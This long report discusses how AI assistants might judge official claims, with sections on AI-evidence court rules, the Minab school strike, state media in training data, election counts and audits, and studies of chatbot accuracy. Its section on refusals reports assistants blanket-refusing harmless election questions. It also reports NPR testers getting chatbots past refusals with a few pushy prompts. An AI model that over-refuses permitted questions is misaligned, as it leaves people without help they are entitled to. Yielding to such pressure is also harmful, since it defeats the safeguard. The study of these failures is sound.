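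To avoid a similar mistake in American courts, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) suggests that courts consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". Its draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party presents without an expert. Judges would consider whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether the other side and independent evaluators could examine it. Asking these questions about Horizon would have exposed many of its problems. However, the committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to AI after complaints that the earlier term was too broad, so the rule probably wouldn't cover an ordinary accounting program.

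### The school in Minab

The Post Office defended a wrong finding for years. The problem after the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 was that the United States published no finding.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran long before the Pentagon had finished investigating. His statement was an accusation by the leader of a country at war, and it had none of the signs of a reliable procedure. An assistant that treated it as an official finding would have told users that Iran had hit its own school.

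The investigation began in March. It was in its final stages by 19 June, according to KABC-AM's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

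In September, officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's openly partisan newsletter summarises their account. The account is fairly strong evidence because the officials were describing failures by their own side, but their anonymity weakens it, since outsiders can't check their motives or what they left out.

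The Pentagon's delay in publishing the report is weak evidence that the report blames it. Suppose that within nine months the Pentagon publishes 60 percent of the reports that clear it, but only 30 percent of those that blame it. A report that blames the Pentagon is then 70/40, or 1.75, times as likely to be unpublished after nine months as one that clears it. That justifies some suspicion but doesn't show what the report contains.

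The Jerusalem Post describes the investigation as independent, and the investigators may well have been free to reach their own conclusions. But the Pentagon controlled the release of the findings, so outsiders could not test them. An assistant asked who was responsible should say that the available evidence points to an American strike, that the reported causes come from officials describing an unreleased review, and that the Pentagon has published no findings. It should not wait for an official report before answering, because a government could then prevent an answer by staying silent.

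### When a government's line is in the training data

Official claims can also influence an assistant without appearing in its search results, because its training data includes state media web pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gathered 118 million state media articles in 114 languages to measure how common such pages are. State media makes up a substantial share of web data in several languages with little other material online, reaching 17.8 percent for Uyghur.

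Among state media pages in English web collections, the share from outlets whose content the government controls rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The English state media used to train models therefore now come almost entirely from outlets with no editorial freedom. These figures cover only state media, so they don't show how much of the English web is propaganda.

Governments also differ in what they publish for foreigners. Russia's English-language state media cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. A model may therefore learn a Russian official view of an event in a third country but no Ukrainian one, whereas on Crimea the two countries take opposite positions.

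*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents evidence that this material affects models' answers. A thousand articles that follow one ministry's instructions are no stronger evidence than the ministry's own statement. But models learn from how often a claim appears, and ordinary training doesn't identify the articles as coming from a single source. Schuster and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale, where repetition alone reversed models' preference for more credible sources.

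Some developers filter state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes special filtering of Russian-language data for this purpose. One reason it gives is that Russian law punishes the expression of opposing views on some subjects, such as gay rights. Russian web pages on those subjects therefore agree partly because dissent is illegal, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Russians think or what is true.

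Filtering a government's statements out of the training data leaves a model unable to explain what that government claims or identify what it admits. Someone also has to decide which outlets to exclude. *TildeOpen LLM* cites the decisions of Latvia's media regulator, another official body whose findings may or may not deserve deference.

When independent reporting is easy to find, search can correct much of this. Assistants rejected most of the Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories in the August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. The risk is probably greatest for someone who asks in a language such as Uyghur, which may have little independent reporting.

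### How courts handle a claim that a recording is fake

When one side in a US federal case calls the other's recording a deepfake, the party offering the recording normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is, under Rule 901(a). Testimony from a witness who was there and recognises the scene is usually enough. The jury then decides whether the recording is genuine. A news report that a judge "admitted" a video therefore doesn't mean that the judge found it genuine, and an assistant shouldn't present it that way.

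The Advisory Committee has drafted a stricter procedure, Rule 901(c), for alleged AI fakes. The party that calls a recording fake would first have to present evidence, not just a denial, from which a reasonable person could find that someone had fabricated it with AI. If it did, the side offering the recording would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would not normally be enough, because a good fake could deceive the witness too.

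In the bribery video example from the previous section, the minister's denial barely changed the chance that the video was fake, so the court would not investigate because of the denial alone. The detector alarm might be enough to require an answer from the side offering the video, if the judge accepted the detector as reliable. That side could then produce the independent second recording, and the judge would admit the video.

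The draft rule doesn't deal directly with jurors who conclude that they can't trust any recording. The committee thinks judges can already prevent lawyers from encouraging that conclusion. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the judgment for the defendant was set aside.

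None of this is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided it didn't need to change Rule 901 for now, but kept the draft ready in case it did. It had found few cases, and only 15 judges in a survey had dealt with deepfake issues. Baker Botts, an American law firm, notes that the committee has studied the proposal over six meetings without publishing it for comment. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the two draft rules, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

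That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge courts. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

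*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council published guidance for judges in October. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidance creates no new law. Under the guidance, judges should not accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but they should not automatically dismiss it. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

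### Is it fair to ask the accused for evidence?

The American draft could disadvantage a defendant who suspects that a recording is fake but can't afford an expert or doesn't have the original file. This matters especially at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Its founding treaty forbids judges to shift the burden of proof to the accused or to require the accused to rebut evidence.

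*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* argues that the court can still reject a bare claim that a video might be fake. It proposes that the side offering a recording first explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The objector would then have to give a specific reason for doubt, such as a missing original, conflicting versions or a credible detector alert about one part of the file. This is less demanding than the American draft, because a reason can justify a closer look even if it would not support a finding of fakery. The objector would not have to prove anything, and the prosecution would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

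The proposal compares this to the court's existing rule that defendants must give notice if they plan to use an alibi. The notice lets the other side prepare but doesn't make defendants prove their innocence. The standard would also be lower for a defendant who lacked the original file because the prosecution held it. Otherwise, prosecutors could defeat an objection by withholding the evidence needed to support it, much as happened to the sub-postmasters.

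If the objection were specific enough, judges would match their response to the recording's importance. They might order the release of the original file, hear an expert or give the recording less weight, and would exclude it only in exceptional cases. They would treat a missing provenance record as neutral, since witnesses in war zones rarely have equipment that creates one. No chamber of the court has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind, so nobody knows whether its judges would accept the argument.

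### What an assistant can borrow from the courts

An assistant can decline to treat a bare denial as a reason to doubt a recording. If a minister calls a video fake, it can report the denial and ask what supports it. It should apply the same standard to everyone, including a government that dismisses footage of its own soldiers. But it should ask for less evidence from people who can't obtain the original file, as the proposal for The Hague would. If a prisoner says that guards edited a video, it is much harder for the prisoner to prove the claim than for the prison to disprove it.

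Other parts of a trial have no equivalent in a conversation with an assistant. A judge can order someone to hand over a file, let each side question the other's witnesses and punish people who lie. An assistant usually hears from one person and sees only what that person uploads or what a search finds. It should therefore be less confident than a court that has properly tested the same recording, and should change its estimate if such a court later reaches a finding.

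An assistant should not copy an institution's rules when they serve purposes besides finding the truth. Criminal courts acquit people who are probably guilty because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal, and they sometimes exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally. A user who wants to know what happened needs an estimate based on all the evidence. An assistant can also say that a claim is 60 percent likely, because it doesn't eventually have to rule for one side as a court does.

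An assistant's verdict would have trouble meeting the American committee's draft standards. If a party offered a screenshot of an assistant calling a video fake, draft Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system had reliably reached that answer. Few users could provide that explanation, and tests so far suggest that the companies that run the assistants might struggle to as well.

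## How should an assistant answer questions about an election result?

Election officials usually publish several results for an election, and some deserve more confidence than others. Election-night figures cover only some of the ballots. The final figures, published a few weeks later, cover all the valid ballots, but a recount or a court can still change them. When someone asks an assistant who won, it needs to identify which of these figures it has found.

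### The stages of a count

The names and deadlines of the steps after an election vary between countries and between American states, and some states audit before they certify. The table shows a typical American order of steps for a race between candidates A and B.

| Stage | What is known | What can still change | An accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial count | Votes from the places that have reported | The leader, if the remaining ballots differ | "A leads by four points with 60 percent counted. Most of the rest are postal votes, which have favoured B." |
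| Media projection | Analysts think one candidate can't catch up | The margin, and occasionally the winner | "The Associated Press projects that B has won. Officials are still counting." |
| Canvass | A nearly complete count that officials are checking | Disputed ballots and reporting mistakes | "B leads by 5,600 votes in the unofficial count. Officials expect to finish checking on 17 November." |
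| Certification | A checked count that officials have declared final | The result, after a recount or court order | "The state certified B's win today. A can still ask for a recount." |
| Audit or recount | What the paper ballots show | Usually a few votes, but the winner if the race was very close | "A hand check of 600 ballots supported B's win." |
| Court challenge | The certified result and each side's evidence | The count, or whether the election stands | "B is the certified winner. A has sued, and the court has not ruled." |

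Most people learn who won from a media projection, which has no legal force. Analysts at a news organisation declare a winner when they think the trailing candidate can no longer catch up, often long before officials finish counting. They are usually right, but on election night in 2000, American television networks projected that Al Gore had won Florida, retracted that, then projected that George W. Bush had won it and retracted that too. An assistant should say who made a projection and not call it an official result.

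During the canvass, officials compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, decide which disputed ballots to accept, and correct mistakes in the first figures. In Antrim County, Michigan, which is strongly Republican, early figures from the 2020 presidential election wrongly showed Joe Biden about 3,000 votes ahead because election staff had not updated some equipment after a late change to the ballot. Officials corrected the figures within days, which put Donald Trump well ahead, and a hand count in December changed his lead by only 12 votes. An assistant would have been wrong to repeat the first figures or to treat the later correction as a sign of fraud.

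Certifying a result is normally a legal duty, and a refusal to certify isn't evidence that the count was wrong. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines, though they couldn't point to any error in the count. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and they did. Before they did, an accurate answer would have reported both that they had refused and that they had no evidence of an error.

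Recounts rarely change the winner unless the margin is tiny. After the canvass of Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Norm Coleman led Al Franken by 215 votes out of nearly three million. A hand recount put Franken ahead by 225, and a court case over rejected absentee ballots extended his lead to 312.

Many election lawsuits end before a judge examines the evidence, for example because the person suing had no right to bring the case. An assistant should not describe such a ruling as a finding that there was no fraud.

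### How a leader can lose without fraud

Suppose A leads B by 52 to 48 with 60 percent of the votes counted, and the remaining 40 percent split 40 to 60. A's final share is

0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 40 = 47.2 percent

and B wins with 52.8 percent. In an election with a million votes, A goes from 24,000 ahead to 56,000 behind, although nobody has altered a ballot.

The same formula gives the share of the remaining votes that A needs. If they split 47 to 53, A finishes on exactly 50 percent, so A needs more than 47 percent of them to win. An assistant can compare that figure with A's share of similar ballots that officials have already counted. If only postal votes remain, and A has been getting 40 percent of those, B is the likely winner even though A leads.

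Votes counted late often differ from those counted early because of who casts them and when officials may count them. In 2020 Trump discouraged his supporters from voting by post, so postal ballots leaned heavily towards Biden. Pennsylvania's officials could not open them until the morning of election day. Trump led there by several hundred thousand votes on election night and lost by about 80,000. Florida processed its postal ballots early and reported them first, so Biden led there early in the count before Trump won.

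Forecasters had predicted for months that Pennsylvania's results would shift as late ballots were counted. An honest count was almost as likely to produce the shift as a dishonest one, so the shift was little evidence of fraud. A shift would be more suspicious if the late ballots came from the same kinds of voters as the early ones, or if some polling places reported more votes than voters.

Asked about such a shift while counting continues, an assistant might answer:

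> B has overtaken A because the county is now counting postal ballots, and B has won about 60 percent of those so far. The county said before the election that it would count them last. B leads by 20,000 votes and about 90,000 ballots remain, so A would need about 61 percent of them to win. I last checked the county's website at 7 a.m. on 4 November.

### How a sample of ballots can confirm a winner

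A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of sampled ballots with a set risk limit, which Stark (2022) defines as the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong election outcome before that outcome becomes final. If the limit is 5 percent and the outcome is wrong, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the audit will end without a full hand count. "Outcome" means who won, so an audit can confirm the outcome even if the published totals are slightly off.

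Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, describe the method that became the most widely tried. Auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score, T, which starts at 1. If the reported winner's share of the two-candidate vote is s, each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 2s, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s). For a reported result of 55 to 45, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9. The auditors accept the outcome once T reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5 percent limit. Until then they keep drawing, and if necessary they count every ballot by hand.

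T is a likelihood ratio that compares the reported result with an exact tie. In a real tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply T by 1.1 as by 0.9, so on average T stays at 1. T then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the auditors have at most a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly accepting the outcome. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is smaller.

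*DiffSum* (2015) gives a simple estimate of the average number of ballots that BRAVO needs when the reported result is right:

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

Here α is the risk limit and m is the winner's margin as a fraction of the vote. With a 5 percent risk limit, the numerator is about 6.

| Margin | Calculation | Average sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 / 0.10² | About 600 ballots |
| 5 points | 6 / 0.05² | About 2,400 ballots |
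| 2 points | 6 / 0.02² | About 15,000 ballots |

These figures follow from how fast T grows. At a ten-point margin, the natural logarithm of T rises by an average of about 0.005 per ballot. It has to reach ln(20), or about 3, which takes about 3/0.005 = 600 ballots. At a two-point margin, it rises by only about 0.0002 per ballot, so the audit needs about 15,000 ballots. The formula also roughly matches simulations. For a 20-point margin and a 10 percent risk limit, it gives 115 ballots, and *ClipAudit* (2017) reports an average of 119 in simulated audits.

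An audit can take much longer than average if the sample is unlucky. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round, officials need two to four times the average number of ballots, according to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018).

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots an audit needs to sample. For 255 statewide presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots per state. But very close races need much larger samples. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point, for which the formula gives a sample of nearly a million ballots. Officials there counted all five million by hand.

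An assistant could easily misreport a risk limit of 5 percent as a 5 percent chance that the confirmed winner really lost. If 1 in 100 reported outcomes were wrong before any audit, 100 of 10,000 elections would have the wrong winner. Audits would confirm at most about five of these, along with the 9,900 correct outcomes, so the chance that a confirmed winner really lost would be at most about 0.05 percent.

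An audit also depends on trustworthy ballots. Appel and Stark (2020) argue that officials can use a trustworthy paper trail to check or correct a computer count. Verified Voting (2020), an American group that campaigns for paper records, recommends separate checks that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Even a perfect hand count can't show that every voter was eligible. An assistant should therefore say that an audit confirmed the count, rather than that it proved the election fair.

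### Four disputed elections

The simplest rule for an assistant would be to repeat the official result. That rule works for the 2020 American presidential election because many separate checks supported the result. Georgia's hand count and a later machine recount both confirmed that Biden had won the state. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits, some of them after examining the evidence. Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. Barr and many of the officials who certified Biden's wins were Republicans, which makes their findings stronger evidence.

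The rule fails for Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024. The electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2 percent, but it never published results for individual polling stations. Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses can take a copy. The opposition collected sheets from more than 80 percent of the machines and posted them online, and these sheets showed Edmundo González winning by about two to one. The council could have exposed any forgeries by publishing its own copies, but didn't. Venezuela's supreme court endorsed Maduro's victory anyway, so an assistant that deferred to the courts would have made the same mistake.

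The vote totals in the council's first announcement were also odd. It gave Maduro 5,150,092 of 10,058,774 votes, which is exactly 51.2 percent of the total, rounded to the nearest vote. González's total was exactly 44.2 percent and the other candidates' combined total exactly 4.6 percent, rounded the same way. Real counts almost never produce such round percentages, so someone had apparently calculated the votes from the percentages. This is a good reason to distrust the announcement, but the tally sheets are much better evidence of who won.

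In May 2019, Malawi's electoral commission declared that President Peter Mutharika had beaten Lazarus Chakwera by 38.6 to 35.4 percent. European Union observers had been broadly positive about voting day, but someone had altered many of the tally sheets with correction fluid. In February 2020, the constitutional court annulled the result because of widespread irregularities and ordered a new election, but it did not find that Chakwera had won. Chakwera won the new election with about 59 percent, but another leading candidate had joined forces with him by then, so the second result doesn't show who would have won an honest count in 2019. Before the ruling, an accurate answer would have named Mutharika as the declared winner and described the altered sheets and the court case.

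In Bolivia, the best-known evidence of fraud turned out to be weak. President Evo Morales needed at least 40 percent of the vote and a ten-point lead to avoid a runoff in October 2019. Officials stopped updating an unofficial quick count when it was about 84 percent complete and he led by 7.9 points. When they resumed almost a day later, his lead was just over ten points. Observers from the Organization of American States called the change hard to explain. Protests grew, and Morales resigned in November after the head of the armed forces urged him to go.

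By the late-count formula, Morales had to win the last 16 percent of the vote by about 21 points to reach a ten-point lead overall. That was plausible, since many of the late tally sheets came from rural areas where he was popular. Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later found that differences between regions and between rural and urban areas explained most of the trend. They also found that an apparent late surge, which the observers had presented as evidence of fraud, came from errors in the statistical analysis. But the observers had also reported undeclared computer servers and forged signatures on tally sheets, which the new analysis did not address. An assistant should say that the late shift is poor evidence of fraud and that the other allegations need separate answers.

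No fixed list of trusted bodies would have given the right answer in all four countries. The electoral authority was wrong in Venezuela, and the supreme court backed it. International observers missed serious problems in Malawi and relied on a faulty analysis in Bolivia. An assistant will do better if it checks whether officials published results for each polling place, and whether their opponents could compare these with their own copies or with the ballots. These checks apply the general grounds for deference, such as published records and open challenge, to elections.

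American assistants may face this problem at home. Hendrix (2026) discusses it with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Norden said that when the center tested chatbots, many of the broken links they gave were to federal government pages, and the Trump administration had taken down a lot of those pages. He did not know what chatbots would do if a formerly trusted agency began posting false information.

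### How well do assistants answer election questions?

Recent assistants have been better at rejecting familiar fraud claims than at explaining how to vote. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six assistants in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. They asked 15 ordinary questions and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims for each of ten American states, in English and Spanish.

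The assistants refuted the claims in 91 percent of the leading questions in English and endorsed them in about 1 percent. They did worse on claims that had received less news coverage or were harder to pin down. Five of the six assistants failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", or collecting other people's ballots, in North Carolina. A flat denial might also have been inaccurate, since state officials threw out a 2018 congressional election there over illegally handled absentee ballots.

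The Brennan Center report that Hendrix quotes in the interview with Norden found a similar pattern. The chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning, but one response in three contained a factual error. Such errors could give a suspicious user a reason to reject the whole answer. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) and others have run experiments on the separate question of whether these answers change trust in elections.

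On the ordinary questions, 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of the Spanish answers. Most of the other English answers only left something out, but 12 percent of all English answers were outdated or wrong.

Some of the errors concerned what happens after election day. For Arizona, every assistant except Gemini gave an outdated deadline of five business days for voters to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot. The law for 2026 allowed five calendar days. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a broader pattern of "false certainty", in which assistants gave definite answers about rules that had recently changed or depended on the voter's circumstances. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, probably because the assistant had not searched the web.

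The consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October 2026 for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and Bot Mutiny summarises them in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were outdated or wrong, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

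Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the testers did part of their research through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Assistants had even more trouble working out what would be on a particular voter's ballot. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. Of these, 48 percent named no congressional district, and 22 percent of the rest named the wrong one. So about 41 percent of all guides named the right district and about 11 percent named the wrong one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms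 Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a "nearly 48-percent error rate", but that figure is the share of guides that named no district.

The Post traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing a small site whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop". Amazon said it had found the cause of its assistant's errors and had stopped the assistant from making voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, but the partnerships had not prevented the errors.

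Other tests report very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections had at least one factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in January and February 2026. The error rate had been 7 to 8 percent the previous autumn. Most of its questions were basic, such as when a state would hold its primary, but ChatGPT still left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. Error rates are hard to compare unless the tests used similar questions and treated omissions the same way.

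These findings all date from before the polls closed on 3 November 2026, so they do not show how assistants reported the midterm results. A good test would be to ask assistants the same questions repeatedly, from the first partial count to certification, and check whether each answer correctly described the stage the count had reached.

### What refusing to answer costs

Companies can avoid some errors by having their assistants refuse election questions, which looked like a reasonable precaution in 2024. The Brennan Center notes that Grok repeated false election information for more than a week that year before X corrected it, while other companies sent users to nonpartisan sites such as CanIVote.org.

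*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) studied refusals by Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages during the 2024 European and American elections. Copilot appeared to have a separate filter that replaced answers to election questions with a stock message. A filter like this can block harmless questions and let harmful ones through. The study also found major inconsistencies between languages, so whether people got an answer could depend on the language they used.

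In February 2026, partway through States United's study, Google began replacing many of its written summaries for election searches with lists of links. This allowed States United to measure one disadvantage of withholding answers. Before the change, 55.6 percent of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website. None of the links-only responses mentioned it in words, although some linked to government sites. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but voters no longer had any guidance on which to open first. The study found no errors in the written summaries from the same round, so the change prevented no errors that the study could detect.

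Refusals can also be too easy to get around to offer much protection. NPR asked five chatbots for voting recommendations in New York races while posing as voters with different views. All five refused at first. According to Bot Mutiny, all but Gemini then gave at least some of these supposed voters a list of candidates after two or three prompts, often once the tester claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.

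Refusing to predict a winner probably harms users less. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Many of the models refused to predict who would win the presidential election, so the researchers inferred predictions from the models' answers about how all voters, Kamala Harris's voters and Trump's voters would each respond to exit-poll questions. Suppose a model estimates that 60 percent of all voters, 80 percent of Harris's voters and 30 percent of Trump's would agree with a statement. If everyone voted for one of the two, those estimates imply that Harris gets 60 percent of the vote.

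The models' inferred predictions favoured Harris on some exit-poll questions and Trump on others, so the models were not withholding a reliable forecast when they refused to answer. Cen and colleagues also found that the models' behaviour sometimes shifted abruptly during the campaign, in some cases with no known explanation. A voter who asked the same question in August and October might have got noticeably different answers without knowing why.

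The good reasons for an assistant not to recommend or predict a winner don't apply to questions about a count that is under way or complete. Someone who asks on election night whether a late swing is fraud and gets only a stock message may turn to the candidate who is alleging it. An assistant that can't find current figures can still explain which ballots officials count last and link to the election office. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned an official state site in 88.2 percent of its answers about where to find the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6 percent of its answers to other questions. Assistants could refer people to officials as routinely for questions about results as they do for questions about polling places.

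## How do people respond to an assistant's doubts, errors and perceived politics?

A voter who reads that a rumour about the vote count is "unconfirmed" may believe it more, less or just as much as before. An assistant can therefore judge the evidence well and still leave people with a mistaken belief, especially if they suspect it of favouring the other party. Most experiments on this have used American participants and news headlines, so they provide only indirect evidence about responses to disputed recordings.

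### An early experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

The best-known experiment on AI fact-checks tested a model that is now several generations old. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Each participant said either whether they believed the headlines or whether they would share them. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw fact-checks by people, a third also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks.

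ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four of them false and was unsure about 13. Its accuracy was 52 percent if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses that figure in a reanalysis of the data.

On average, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines. But belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly marked false fell by 12.75 percentage points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The human fact-checks improved discernment by about 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

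The experiment can't show whether people respond worse to AI than to human fact-checkers, though it is often taken as evidence that they do, because the quality of the fact-checks could also explain the result. ChatGPT failed to confirm 17 of the 20 true headlines, so it gave people little reason to believe them. The finding about doubt also rests on only two false headlines, and something peculiar to those two could explain it.

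People who chose to open ChatGPT's fact-checks believed false headlines more often than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled those headlines false. As DeVerna and colleagues note, this doesn't show that the fact-checks caused the belief. People may have opened them for headlines they already found plausible.

### What newer models change

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with a much better fact-checker, a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after questioning the chatbot about each one. The chatbot began every answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". It correctly judged 80 to 91 percent of the true headlines and 85 to 91 percent of the false ones, depending on the version and the experiment.

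The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment before the second.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

These results confirm the earlier finding that people follow wrong answers. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. A chatbot that always answered "True" or "False" would have to be right on more than about 51 percent of true headlines (0.96/(0.93 + 0.96)) to raise average trust in them. The 2026 chatbot did far better than that. ChatGPT 3.5 gave a verdict on seven true headlines and got three (43 percent) right, which may be why it didn't help.

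The newer experiments also limit the earlier conclusion by showing that AI fact-checks can improve people's judgement when most of the fact-checks are correct. Renault and colleagues found the same in their experiment with Grok and Perplexity. However, He and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The chatbot also had instructions to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which would be little help with a video that appeared an hour ago.

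The evidence on doubt is less consistent. "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, whereas ChatGPT 3.5's uncertainty had raised belief in them. The wording might explain this. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support, while "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning. But nobody has compared the two directly.

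Calling true headlines "Unverifiable" lowered trust in one experiment and slightly raised it in the other. The drop is a problem if public trust is meant to match the evidence. If an election office correctly reports a delay and an assistant calls the report unverifiable, some people may trust the office less even though the assistant found no evidence against the report.

### Numerical ranges and verbal hedges

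Officials and journalists often avoid mentioning uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw only the figure, and some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Only this verbal statement significantly lowered trust in the figure. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

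The other online experiments gave broadly similar results. Across all four, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the figure, but a verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. People's opinions of immigration affected how much they trusted immigration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

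On the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, either alone or with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The range made the figure seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. A single hedging word such as "estimated" had little effect, because most people didn't seem to notice it. An assistant that adds only "reportedly" to a doubtful claim is therefore probably not alerting most readers to the doubt.

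But the numerical range was also more precise than "somewhat higher or lower", which left readers to guess how large the uncertainty was. A precise verbal statement might have done as well as the range. When the researchers halved or doubled the range, readers did not see the figure as significantly more or less uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

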